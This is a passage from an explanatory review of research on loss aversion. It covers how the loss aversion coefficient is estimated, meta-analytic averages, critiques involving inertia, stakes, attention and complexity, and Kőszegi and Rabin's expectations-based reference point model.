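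Their main version had 20 questions, each a choice between a sure amount and an even bet. Bets with only gains or only losses helped to measure the curvature of the value function, and mixed bets then helped to measure λ. DOSE can allow for occasional mistakes because one odd answer shifts the probabilities without ruling anything out. But it relies on a formula for the value function, and the starting assumptions still influence the result when there are few questions. The average λ at the start was 2.3, so a short series of questions should tend to make people look more loss averse than they are.

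Researchers can also collect many decisions and fit a model to them afterwards. In an accept–reject task, each participant sees dozens or hundreds of even bets with different gains and losses. The researcher then fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting yes-or-no answers:

log-odds of accepting = a + b × gain − c × loss

If the value function is straight and the decision weights are equal, λ is c ÷ b. Brain-imaging studies often use this task because it is simple enough to do in a scanner. Other studies still use it too. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration*, for example, calculated λ this way from 144 bets in Taiwan dollars.

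The term a represents a general willingness or reluctance to gamble, whatever the amounts, and it makes λ harder to measure. The person who is indifferent to a bet to win $20 or lose $10 might give losses twice the weight of gains and have no general reluctance to gamble. Or they might give gains and losses equal weight but want the gain to exceed the loss by $10 before they gamble, so that 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. Bets of other sizes can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose one bet is to win $40 or lose $20, and another is to win $12 or lose $6. The first kind of person is still indifferent to both, while the second accepts the larger bet and refuses the smaller one.

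In practice, the two are hard to separate because people's answers vary from one bet to the next. In *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual's Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, Walasek and Stewart tested this by simulating answers to 100 bets from participants with a known λ, then estimating λ with the same model. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate was below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%.

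Asking more questions makes the estimates more precise, but only slowly. In a second simulation, with a true λ of about 1.26, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 0.21 after 64 choices and 0.07 after 640. Errors of this size need not matter much for the average of a large group. They matter more when a study tries to link each person's λ to their brain activity or personality, since many participants may differ by only a few tenths. Walasek and Stewart found that the share of bets a person accepted was much more reliable than λ. That share measures how willing someone is to take mixed gambles, but it cannot distinguish loss aversion from a general reluctance to gamble.

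### Where 2.25 came from

Tversky and Kahneman's median loss aversion estimate of 2.25 became the standard figure despite resting on little evidence. It came from 25 graduate students at leading universities on the American west coast, whose choices over three sessions did not affect how much they earned. Brown and colleagues note that the 1992 paper gave neither a mean nor any measure of how much the estimates varied between students.

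With 25 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the eighth-lowest value to the eighth-highest. Without the individual values, readers cannot tell whether that range is narrow or wide. Financial economists have still used the median estimate of 2.25 in models of share prices for decades. Barberis, Jin and Wang, who study such models, acknowledged in 2020 that the estimate was old and came from few people. They argued for using a wide range of studies.

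### Three attempts at an average

Brown and colleagues conducted the largest meta-analysis of λ, combining the results of many studies. They started with 1,547 papers from a database search and kept every empirical paper that estimated a loss aversion coefficient. The data in these papers come from laboratory experiments, surveys, stock prices, television game shows and, in one study, monkeys. They excluded papers that only compared WTA with WTP, because most of those were not designed to measure λ.

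Brown and colleagues use a statistical model that gives more weight to precise estimates and allows for real differences between papers. In the final version of the study, they report a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.820 and 2.102. Both 1 and 2.25 are outside that interval.

The interval is narrow because it is for the average, and individual papers differ far more. In the earlier working paper, the standard deviation between papers was about 0.74. Under the skewed distribution that the model assumes, this implies that about 95% of papers would have a true λ between roughly 0.9 and 3.8. The many study features that the researchers recorded, such as participants, rewards and method, explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates.

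In *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (2018, with a later version from 2024), Walasek, Mullett and Stewart used only published mixed-gamble experiments whose original data they could obtain. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to each dataset, with gains and losses raised to the same power, rather than averaging the reported values. Their 19 estimates of loss aversion averaged 1.31. According to Zeif and Yechiam, the lower end of the confidence interval was 1.1, and only six of the 19 showed statistically significant loss aversion.

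Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) analyzed studies of how shoppers choose between brands, where a price above the expected one counts as a loss and a price below it as a gain. According to Brown and colleagues, Neumann and Böckenholt's basic model gave a λ of 1.49, and a model that allowed for differences between the studies gave 1.73.

| | Included | Estimates | Method | Average λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
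| Brown and colleagues | Any empirical paper that estimated λ | 607 from 150 papers | Combined reported values | 1.955 |
| Walasek and colleagues | Published experiments on mixed gambles with available data | 19 from 17 papers | Fitted one model to the original data | 1.31 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | Studies of brand choice | 109 from 33 studies | Combined logarithms of reported values | 1.49 or 1.73 |

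The first two averages differ partly because they cover different studies, but how researchers summarise λ also matters. Brown and colleagues found 85 cases in which a paper gave both the mean and the median λ for the same group. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. λ cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few very high values can pull up the mean. The mean is also pulled up when two people have equal and opposite biases. If one counts losses double and the other counts gains double, their values of λ are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25.

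Brown and colleagues' method gives extreme values less influence because they usually have large margins of error. But it keeps each paper's assumptions, which alone can change λ by several tenths, as the $20/$10 example shows. Walasek and colleagues removed much of that variation by using one model throughout, but they had to leave out most of the literature, including studies with adaptive questions. Their 19 datasets may not represent the rest. Nobody has yet refitted the other studies with that model, so we don't know how much of the gap between the two papers' estimates comes from the model and how much from the choice of studies. For an average experiment on gambles, any λ from about 1.3 to 2 is defensible.

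### Results that researchers may not have reported

If researchers or journals prefer results that show loss aversion, studies with a λ near or below 1 may stay unpublished, and the average of the published estimates will be too high. Brown and colleagues checked for this bias by plotting each estimate against its margin of error. Without selective reporting, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. In their data, many imprecise estimates were far above the average and hardly any were as far below it.

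Brown and colleagues also found a cluster of low but apparently very precise estimates. This could mean that the true λ is around 0.8 to 1 and that journals publish imprecise studies mostly when they happen to overestimate it. Brown and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the cluster appears only among studies that reported standard errors, the usual measure of imprecision, and they see no reason for journals to be biased only towards those studies. They think low estimates look precise because λ cannot go below zero. In support of this, their online appendix reports that the size of λ alone explains 51% of the variation in its standard errors.

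In Brown and colleagues' data, working papers gave λ values of roughly 1.7, about 0.27 lower than published papers, though the difference was not statistically significant. Neumann and Böckenholt also found lower values in unpublished studies. Walasek and colleagues' approach prevents the original researchers from selecting the model with the most striking λ, but it cannot correct for experiments that were never published. The evidence suggests that selective reporting has raised the average somewhat, but not that it explains all of the loss aversion found in these experiments.

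### Learning the odds by experience

Almost all of these studies tell people the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Outside the laboratory, people often have to learn the odds for themselves. In *Is there a description-experience gap in loss aversion?*, Busch and Pachur compared the two situations by reanalysing all the datasets they could find that tested both with mixed gambles.

In the experience version, participants might see two unlabelled options. One always gives 0, while the other gives 12 half the time and −10 the other half. They draw from each option as often as they like without winning or losing anything, and then make one choice that counts. In most of the datasets, people gave losses more weight than gains, whether they had read the odds or learned them by drawing.

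Whether loss aversion differs between the two kinds of choice is less settled. An earlier poster by Busch and Pachur covered six datasets and found a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from no difference with the data available. Their 2025 conference abstract concludes that loss aversion is higher when people learn from experience. The two results could be compatible if the effect is small, and Busch and Pachur called for larger studies in which the same people face both kinds of choice.

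### How people differ

The average λ can be almost 2 even if many people are not loss averse. Chapman and colleagues studied three samples chosen to represent US adults, 3,000 people in total. In their simplest test, 1,000 people were offered a 50-50 bet to win $10 or lose $12, and 60% accepted, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Accepting the bet implies a λ below about 0.83 if the value function is straight.

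Before seeing the result, 87 experts predicted on average that 31% of the students and 30% of the general population would accept the bet. Their average prediction was almost exactly right for the students but badly wrong for the general population. Only 10% of the experts said they would accept the bet themselves.

The fuller DOSE measurements gave similar results. In three measurements, 57%, 47% and 55% of the general population were gain-seeking, compared with 32%, 22% and 16% of students in the corresponding measurements. In the 20-question version, a third of the general population had a λ below 0.57 and another third had one above 1.23. The typical American in this sample therefore gave gains and losses roughly equal weight.

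These participants did not simply enjoy gambling, since only 39% preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, even though the gamble was worth $7.50 on average. Chapman and colleagues tested a more plausible explanation, that participants took more risks because the researchers had given them the points they could lose, so the losses may not have felt real. A model based on this explanation fitted the choices very poorly. Removing the people who seemed least attentive did not change the main result.

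People's answers were moderately stable. When surveyed again about six months later, 71% of gain-seeking people were still gain seeking, and 67% of loss-averse people were still loss averse. The correlation between the two measurements of λ was 0.38, similar to the figure for risk aversion. Gain-seeking people were also more likely to report having gambled recently and kept more of their assets in shares, which suggests that the answers were not just noise.

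Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of λ that Chapman and colleagues examined. People who scored higher on reasoning puzzles tended to be more loss averse, but less risk averse when a gamble had no losses. This could help explain why students differ from the general population. Among participants under 35 with a college education, 31% were gain seeking, about the same as in the student samples. Stango and Zinman also found higher loss aversion among Americans with higher cognitive ability, but Andersson and colleagues found no such relationship in Denmark.

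In Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, by contrast, studies of the general population gave somewhat higher values of λ than studies of students. One possible reason is that earlier population surveys could not detect much gain seeking. A Dutch survey by von Gaudecker and colleagues put the median λ at 2.38, but none of its 56 gambles had a negative average payoff, so people who would accept such a gamble had no chance to show it. Chapman and colleagues offered many such gambles and asked students and the general population nearly identical questions, so their evidence on how the two groups differ is stronger.

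Evidence on how loss aversion varies with age and gender is weak. Gupta and Mukherjee, in *A Meta-analysis of Age-related effect on Loss Aversion*, combined seven studies and found a small overall effect of age, but its size and direction depended on how they coded age. Bouchouicha and colleagues applied four common definitions of loss aversion to data from almost 3,000 students in 30 countries, and their conclusions about gender differences depended on the definition. *Gender effects for loss aversion* (2024) has since re-examined the question.

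### How countries differ

The best-known international test of prospect theory provides little information about λ. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) repeated the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper with 4,098 participants in 19 countries. It reproduced the original results for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, though some effects were smaller.

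Those comparisons tested six patterns other than loss aversion, including the switch from caution with gains to risk-taking with losses and the tendency to give small probabilities too much weight. In a press release, Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health nevertheless presented the study as confirming the theory behind loss aversion, and described loss aversion as a preference for small guaranteed outcomes over larger risky ones. That preference is risk aversion, which people can show even when none of the possible outcomes is a loss.

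Direct estimates of λ exist for many countries, but they are unevenly spread. Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 71 countries and regions, largely because of three international projects. One of these, by Wang and colleagues, estimated λ at 1.8 in Vietnam. Of the 185 separate studies in the meta-analysis, 134 took place in Europe or North America, eight in Africa and six in South America.

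## Experiments that dispute what gambles show

All of these estimates treat a refused bet as a sign that people give losses extra weight. But people can refuse bets for other reasons, and critics of loss aversion have designed experiments to test how much those reasons matter.

### Inertia

Someone who turns down a coin toss avoids a possible loss but also leaves things as they are. Gal (2006) argued that a tendency to leave things as they are could by itself explain the refusal. People often have only a vague sense of what a bet is worth to them, and without a clear motive to act they do nothing. Gal offered the same explanation for status quo bias and the endowment effect.

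The wording of the question can help separate inertia from loss aversion. Rejecting is the default when people are asked to accept or reject a bet, but the default is less obvious when they choose between the bet and an option labelled "get 0". Ert and Erev (2013) concluded that people look more loss averse when the safe option is the status quo. Zeif and Yechiam found the same with 401 online participants, who considered 50-50 bets to win $6 or lose between $4 and $8. The average λ was 1.00 with the accept-or-reject wording and 0.84 with the choice wording. The wording also affected responses to bets to win $100.

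So inertia raises λ, but a difference of 0.16 is too small to explain why so many studies find a λ near 2. Zeif and Yechiam used the choice wording throughout a later study, and only 33.5% of participants took an even bet to win or lose $100. A defender of the inertia account could reply that this wording only weakens the default, because someone who picks "get 0" still ends up where they started.

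Gal and Rucker (2018) extended the criticism to the whole literature and concluded that the evidence does not show losses outweighing gains on balance. Simonson and Kivetz replied that loss aversion depends on the situation, but that this is no reason to reject it. Higgins and Liberman responded that researchers should pay more attention to reference points and people's goals, since someone who wants to stay safe may react to a loss differently from someone who wants to get ahead.

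Much of this disagreement is about how widely loss aversion has to hold. A few clear cases of gain seeking refute the claim that people always give losses more weight than gains, but not the claim that most people do so in certain kinds of choice.

### The range of amounts on offer

Walasek and Stewart (2015) made loss aversion appear, vanish and reverse by changing which bets people saw. Their participants accepted or rejected 50-50 bets with gains and losses of up to $20 or $40. When gains went up to $40 and losses only to $20, people looked loss averse. When the ranges were equal, they gave gains and losses about the same weight, and when losses had the wider range, they looked gain seeking.

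The experiment tested decision by sampling, the theory that people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have seen. Suppose the losses are spread evenly up to $20 and the gains up to $40. A $12 loss is then larger than about 60% of the losses, while a $12 gain is larger than only about 30% of the gains, so on this theory the loss seems bigger. This matters for earlier research because many experiments offered larger gains than losses. In a well-known brain-imaging study by Tom and colleagues (2007), for example, the gains went up to $40 and the losses only to $20.

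André and de Langhe (2021) objected that Walasek and Stewart had calculated λ from different bets in each condition, which can change the estimate even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose someone has a true λ of 1 and a value function with an exponent of 0.7. Because sensitivity fades as amounts grow, a $20 loss takes away about 0.41 units of value per dollar, while a $40 gain adds about 0.33. A researcher who compared these two amounts and assumed a linear value function would estimate λ at 1.23. With a $40 loss and a $20 gain, the estimate for the same person would be 0.81.

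When André and de Langhe analysed only the bets that all conditions shared, the pattern disappeared. Walasek and Stewart answered that the range of gains and losses people see does affect which mixed gambles they accept, and that λ is not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

The best way to settle whether the range of losses affects people's choices is to offer the same bet alongside different sets of other bets. Zeif and Yechiam's studies allow a rough comparison. When most of the losses in the list were smaller than the $6 gain, 22.8% of participants took the bet to win or lose $6. When the losses were evenly spaced around $6, 50.7% took it. For a bet to win or lose $100, the corresponding shares were 6.8% and 27%. The two groups came from separate studies that also differed somewhat in wording and in the order of the bets, so the range of losses may not account for the whole difference.

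Only about 30 participants in the original list happened to see the $6 bet first, with no earlier bets to compare it with, and 53% of them took it. Walasek and Stewart's estimates of λ did not prove that the surrounding bets influence people, but together these results suggest that they do, and that an even bet looks poor after several bets that offer much more than they risk.

### Small and large stakes

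Prospect theory's usual formula gives losses the same extra weight whether the stake is $5 or $500. Yechiam (2019) reviewed the studies that inspired the theory and concluded that they did not support this. Many found that people gave extra weight to very large losses but not to smaller ones, and Yechiam argued that later writers had misreported some of these studies as evidence of loss aversion.

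Mrkva and colleagues (2020) defended loss aversion with data from five samples, totalling 17,720 people. They found that people with more knowledge and experience of the subject were less loss averse, but people at every level were loss averse to some degree. According to Zeif and Yechiam, the average λ was above 1 in all of Mrkva and colleagues' studies of lotteries and investments, even for losses of €2 to €7, and above 2.25 in most.

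Zeif and Yechiam repeated these tasks with 400 online participants and also found loss aversion. They then looked for features of the method that might have produced it, including the order of the bets. When losses rose steadily from one bet to the next, the average λ in the small-stakes task was 1.59, compared with 1.32 when the order was random. Zeif and Yechiam suggest that some people treat a rising list like a multiple-choice test and pick the bet with the smallest loss as the "best answer". The order made no significant difference in the $100 task.

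Their next five studies used random order and spaced the losses evenly around the gain:

| Amount to win or lose | Payment | Share who took the even bet | Average λ for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Hypothetical | 50.7% and 52.0% | 0.92 and 0.91 |
| $6 | Real | 68.5% | 0.64 |
| $10 | Hypothetical | 63.8% | Not estimated |
| $20 | Hypothetical | 49.8% | About 1 |
| $40 | Hypothetical | 34.5% | 1.16 |
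| $100 | Hypothetical | 27.0% and 33.5% | 1.45 and 1.64 |

The averages of λ exaggerate the effect of stakes, because the lists were not scaled copies of each other. Here λ is the gain divided by the smallest refused loss. Losses started at $4 in the $6 list, so λ could not exceed 1.5. They started at $25 in the $100 lists, so λ could be as high as 4. If participants had switched from accepting to refusing at a random point, their average λ would have been about 0.88 in the $6 list and between 1.25 and 1.37 in the $100 lists.

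The shares of people who accepted the even bets are better evidence. The same 400 people were offered bets of $10, $20 and $40, and the share who accepted fell by almost half from the smallest stake to the largest. If they had answered at random, the share would have been 50% at every stake.

Refusing the $100 bet does not by itself prove loss aversion, because the bet is exactly fair and even a slightly risk-averse person would refuse it. But 55% of participants also refused a bet with equal chances of winning $100 and losing $70, which is worth $15 on average. Rabin showed that the curvature of utility over total wealth cannot plausibly explain such refusals.

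Whether loss aversion disappears at small stakes is less certain. Only one of the small-stakes studies used real money, and it gave participants $8 to gamble with, so their losses may not have felt real. Using other methods, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, and Chapman and colleagues, found that most students were loss averse for small sums too, though about half of the general population were not. Small stakes therefore seem to reduce loss aversion, but whether it disappears depends on who takes part and how the researchers measure it.

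### Attention

Losses might affect people strongly without getting more weight than gains in their decisions. Yechiam and Hochman (2013) proposed that a possible loss makes people pay more attention to the whole task, including the gains. They had earlier found that losses widened people's pupils and raised their heart rates more than equal gains did, even when their choices showed no loss aversion.

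The two accounts predict different effects from adding a small loss to a good option. Suppose people choose between a sure $30 and an even chance of $80 or nothing, which is worth $40 on average. The researcher then replaces "nothing" with a $1 loss. If people give losses double weight, the gamble becomes slightly less attractive and fewer should take it. If the loss makes them concentrate, more may notice that the gamble is still the better option on average.

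A simple model can compare the effect of giving losses extra weight with the effect of paying closer attention to the payoffs. In this model, the log-odds of taking the gamble equal θ times its advantage over the sure amount, where θ measures how closely people attend to the payoffs. With θ at 0.1 and no loss, the advantage is $10 and 73% take the gamble. Adding a possible $1 loss that gets double weight cuts the advantage to 9 and the share to 71%. If the loss gets normal weight but raises θ to 0.15, the share rises to 81%.

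Yechiam, Retzer and colleagues (2015) reported that minor losses led participants towards options with higher average payoffs rather than towards avoiding losses, which is consistent with the attention account. This is a good reason not to treat a faster heart rate as evidence of a high λ.

However, greater attention cannot explain why people turn down favourable bets. If the prospect of losing $70 had merely made Zeif and Yechiam's participants concentrate, more of them should have accepted a bet worth $15 on average. Attention could also be one of the causes of loss aversion, as well as an alternative explanation, because someone who dwells on a loss may end up giving it more weight. Pachur and colleagues (2018) found that people who spent more time inspecting losses relative to gains tended to have a higher λ.

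### Complexity

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested whether people would look loss averse even when they faced no risk. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes containing sums of money. In one task, 50 boxes contained −$10 and the other 50 contained a positive amount that rose in steps of $2. At each step, participants chose between the set of boxes and a sure $0.

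Each participant valued the boxes under two payment rules. The "lottery" rule would pay the contents of one box that the computer opened at random, and the "mirror" rule would pay the average of all 100 boxes. If the positive amount is $14, the lottery is an even chance of winning $14 or losing $10, and a loss-averse person might well prefer $0. The mirror pays exactly $2, so anyone who prefers $0 to the mirror gives up $2 for nothing, however much they dislike losses.

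In the main experiment, with 184 online participants, the lottery answers implied a λ between 1.5 and almost 2. The same pattern appeared in the mirrors and was about 80% as strong. Oprea also tested gambles with only gains or only losses, where the patterns that prospect theory attributes to probability weighting were 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62).

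Oprea concluded that much of what looks like loss aversion is a mistake. Combining several amounts into one value takes effort, so people use shortcuts that cause similar errors with or without risk. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so difficult arithmetic was not the main problem. But among 113 students with five times the usual incentives, loss aversion was only 54% as strong in the riskless mirrors as in lotteries. Oprea's own results are therefore consistent with some dislike of losses.

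The main criticism is that many participants did not understand the mirrors. Before starting, they answered four multiple-choice questions about each payment rule, and 75% made at least one error. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, argued that these participants were the reason lotteries and mirrors appeared to be valued similarly. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median participant valued mirrors at or close to their true worth but valued lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. This group also showed loss aversion more often in lotteries than in mirrors.

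Simonsohn gave further evidence on the blog Data Colada that Oprea's participants were confused. About 21% of them gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a value near the middle of the list will overvalue a 10% chance of $25 and undervalue a 90% chance, without having any particular attitude to risk. As with the lists of mixed bets, these mistakes do not cancel out.

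In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answered that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each error before moving on, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 10% of participants consistently answered the mirror questions as if they were about lotteries. Oprea also showed that the result depended on using medians. In the error-free group, the average answer still showed loss aversion in the mirrors, and mistakes in mirrors still predicted behaviour in lotteries.

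Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the medians because a few extreme answers can move an average a long way. For the mirror of a 10% chance of $25, only about 3% of error-free participants gave an answer close to the average. The medians and averages are compatible because most people who understood the rules valued the mirrors correctly, while a minority made mistakes that leaned in one direction. The median is the better guide to what most people do. Oprea's claim that mistakes lean towards prospect theory still holds, but it applies to fewer people than the original averages suggested.

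The correlation between answers about lotteries and answers about mirrors is also hard to interpret. It could mean that people use the same shortcuts in both, as Oprea argues, or that some people answer carelessly in both. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea treats careless answers as one of the shortcuts the experiment was meant to detect. The two sides therefore agree that such answers can look like prospect theory. They disagree about how common careless answers were in earlier research, and Oprea's experiment is a poor guide to that because so many of its answers were incoherent.

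*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) accepts that mirrors can produce these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory from general principles of perception, which they expected to apply to choices without risk as well, and they said that it described departures from rational choice. Wakker argues that complexity helps to explain loss aversion rather than replacing it. Oprea likewise says that the patterns are real and that the dispute is about their cause. The cause matters less for predicting choices than for deciding whether those choices reveal what people want.

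### Later tests of the complexity account

Clearer instructions seem to prevent most of the mistakes people make in valuing mirrors. Li, Liu, Niu and Wang repeated Oprea's experiment in 2025, with and without a spoken explanation of the rules. Wu (2025), one of Oprea's critics, summarised the results on Bluesky. With the explanation, more than 90% of participants valued the mirrors correctly, but they were still averse to lotteries that mixed gains and losses. Without it, 61% valued the mirrors correctly. If these results hold up, confusion accounts for most of the apparent loss aversion in mirrors, and something else produces it in lotteries.

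Experiments with simple choices between two options have given conflicting results. Oprea cites a study by Vieider (2023) in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Wu's *No smoke with mirrors* reports large differences between the two in an experiment with 30 such choices.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far, with more than 4,000 participants. It tested risk aversion for small stakes and the common ratio effect, in which people change their preference between two gambles when the chances of winning each shrink by the same proportion. It did not test loss aversion. Risk aversion and the common ratio effect were both strong in risky choices. In similar choices without risk, both patterns became much weaker once the researchers emphasised the absence of risk or excluded people who had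 missed it.

These results count against the view that risky choices are mostly mistakes of the kind people make in mirrors, but they do not show that risky choices are free of mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues found that checking whether people understand the rules misses a substantial share of poor decisions. Oprea and Woodford (2026), in *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, review a broader theory in which people perceive the options imprecisely and choose as well as they can given those perceptions. On this theory, seemingly irrelevant features of a task can change how biased people are, which could also help explain why the surrounding bets matter.

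### Conditions that produce loss aversion

Loss aversion appears most reliably when people consider bets of about $100 or more. At these stakes, it appears even when the list balances gains and losses, the order is random and there is no obvious default. At smaller stakes, researchers can usually produce it by offering a list in which most gains exceed the losses, or by recruiting university students. It is stronger when people are asked to accept or reject each bet, and when the losses are presented in rising order.

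Ert and Erev identified several other conditions that make people avoid mixed gambles more. People do this when the amounts are expressed in large numbers, even if the sums are worth little, and when the experiment also includes very attractive gambles. They also do it in long experiments if they get no feedback and cannot easily work out the average payoffs, and in choices where the cautious option also gives the best chance of coming out ahead.

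Experiments find loss aversion least reliably when the stakes are $20 or less, the gains and losses cover the same range, the order is random, and the participants come from the general public or an online panel. Under those conditions, about half or more of the participants take an even bet, and some studies find gain seeking.

No single λ can describe behaviour across all these conditions. An estimate from a list of €6 bets may reflect the list more than how the same people would treat a loss of €600.

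## What counts as a loss: reference points in theory and in market behaviour

In experiments with gambles, researchers usually assume that people treat no change in their money as neutral, so losing a €6 bet counts as a €6 loss. Most decisions outside the laboratory have no such obvious reference point. Suppose someone bought a flat for $400,000, hears from an agent that it is now worth about $370,000, and receives an offer of $380,000. The offer is a $20,000 loss relative to the purchase price but a $10,000 gain relative to the agent's estimate.

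An economist can explain a refusal by saying that the owner wanted to avoid a loss on the purchase price, and an acceptance by saying that the owner had come to see $370,000 as normal. A theory that can explain either answer afterwards does not predict which one the owner will give. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, call prospect theory "practically unfalsifiable" unless it specifies how the reference point is determined. Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, similarly argue that if researchers choose the reference point case by case, the theory may fit the data only because of that freedom.

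### Holdings, prices, goals and expectations

The most common assumption is that people compare outcomes with what they have now. Present holdings are easy to observe, and the assumption works well for a mug or a coin toss, but less well for pay. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000. The salary adds to the employee's wealth, but they will probably see it as a loss. Present holdings also can't explain why someone who misses a concert they expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, since neither lost anything they owned.

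The price an owner paid is another possible reference point, especially for homes and shares. That price has no direct bearing on what the asset will earn in future, so if it affects the decision to sell, other than through taxes or debts, that is a sign of reference dependence.

People can also measure themselves against a goal. Allen, Dechow, Pope and Wu (2017) examined almost ten million marathon finishing times and found that they cluster just below round numbers such as four hours. A runner on course for 4:01 seems to value saving a minute more than a runner on course for 3:55 does, although pacemakers aiming for round-number times may account for some of the clustering.

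The last candidate for the reference point is what the person expected to happen. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that nearly all the experiments cited as evidence for present holdings fit expectations equally well, because the participants probably expected to keep what they had. The two accounts differ when people expect a change. A shopkeeper expects to sell the stock, so if expectations set the reference point, the shopkeeper loses nothing by selling it but loses the expected money if it doesn't sell.

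Some theorists have tried to derive the reference point from choices instead of assuming it. *Endogenizing Prospect Theory's Reference Point* (Schmidt and Zank, 2010) places it where a person is most sensitive to small changes, which follows from diminishing sensitivity. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) defines it as the outcome that maximises a particular measure of utility. Most empirical researchers still assume a reference point, and they most often test Kőszegi and Rabin's theory.

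### Kőszegi and Rabin's model

In this model, a person's utility from an outcome c, when they expected r, has two parts:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

The first part, m(c), is consumption utility, the ordinary benefit of having c. The second is gain–loss utility, which depends on how far that benefit exceeds or falls short of the benefit the person expected. In the simplest version, μ(x) is ηx for a gain and ηλx for a loss. Here η is the weight on gain–loss utility relative to consumption utility, and λ is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain.

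People often expect a range of outcomes instead of a single one. The model then compares the actual outcome with every outcome the person thought possible and weights each comparison by its probability. Suppose that η is 1, λ is 2, each dollar adds one unit of consumption utility, and someone receives $50:

| What the person expected | Consumption utility | Gain–loss utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
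| $0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| $50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| $100 | 50 | −2 × 50 = −100 | −50 |
| An even chance of $0 or $100 | 50 | ½ × 50 − ½ × 100 = −25 | 25 |

In the last row, the $50 is a gain compared with nothing and a loss compared with $100, and the loss counts for more.

The λ in this model is larger than the λ an observer would infer from the person's choices. Falling a dollar short of expectations lowers this person's utility by 3 units, one of consumption utility and two of gain–loss utility. Exceeding expectations by a dollar raises it by 2 units. The ratio is therefore 1.5, although λ is 2. A researcher who inserts an estimate from gambles directly into the model will understate loss aversion.

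The model also needs a rule for what people expect. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people correctly foresee their circumstances and their own behaviour, so nobody expects to follow a plan that they would later abandon. They call a plan a personal equilibrium if people who expect to follow it would do so.

Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at $60 and knows in advance that they cost $70, with η and λ as before. The model treats shoes and money separately, so a person can gain one while losing the other.

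- If the shopper had planned to buy, buying gives 60 − 70 = −10. Leaving without the shoes saves $70 but means losing the expected shoes, which gives 70 − 2 × 60 = −50. The shopper buys.
- If the shopper had planned not to buy, leaving gives 0. Buying gives −10 from consumption, a gain of 60 in shoes and a loss of 2 × 70 in money, or −90 in total. The shopper leaves.

Both plans are personal equilibria. Kőszegi and Rabin suppose that people pick the personal equilibrium with the highest expected utility, which here is not to buy. A shopper without loss aversion would make the same choice. More generally, the model implies that loss aversion does not affect what people do when they face no uncertainty and choose the best plan they can keep to.

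Uncertainty about the price changes this. Suppose the shopper had expected the shoes to be free with probability q and far too expensive otherwise, and the actual price falls in between. The shopper will now pay at most $40 + $20q, which is $42 if they had expected a 10% chance of free shoes and $58 if they had expected a 90% chance. The maximum rises with q because leaving without the shoes feels like more of a loss when the shopper had counted on having them more.

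Expecting a low price can also have the opposite effect. A shopper who was sure of buying the shoes for $30 would pay up to $70 if the price turned out to be higher, while one who was sure of getting them free would pay only up to $60, because the whole payment would be a loss.

The model gives researchers less freedom than choosing a reference point case by case, but they still have to decide which expectations count. Kőszegi and Rabin use those a person held in the recent past. Someone who learns at the last minute that a long-expected $100 is not coming will still feel the loss, even though they no longer expect the money. Researchers must judge how long this lasts. In many laboratory tests, they assume that expectations have already adjusted to the choice the participant is making.

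### Testing expectations in the laboratory

Abeler and colleagues changed what people expected to earn without changing the reward for working. Students in Bonn counted zeros in tables of digits for 20 cents a table and could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Before starting, each chose one of two sealed envelopes, which determined whether they would receive their accumulated earnings or a fixed sum. The fixed sum was €3 for one group of 60 and €7 for another.

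Under standard theory, the fixed sum should not affect how much a student works, because working doesn't change it. Each table adds an even chance of 20 cents, or 10 cents on average. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, with η at 1 and λ at 2, each table is worth 15 cents while earnings are below the fixed sum, because it narrows a possible loss. Above the fixed sum, each table is worth only 5 cents, because further earnings increase what the student could lose if their envelope gives them the fixed sum. Many students should therefore stop exactly when their earnings reach the fixed sum.

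The results matched this prediction fairly well. Students stopped at €7.37 on average when the fixed sum was €3 and at €9.22 when it was €7. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at exactly €3, compared with 1.7% in the €7 group. At exactly €7, 3.3% of the €3 group stopped, compared with 16.7% of the €7 group.

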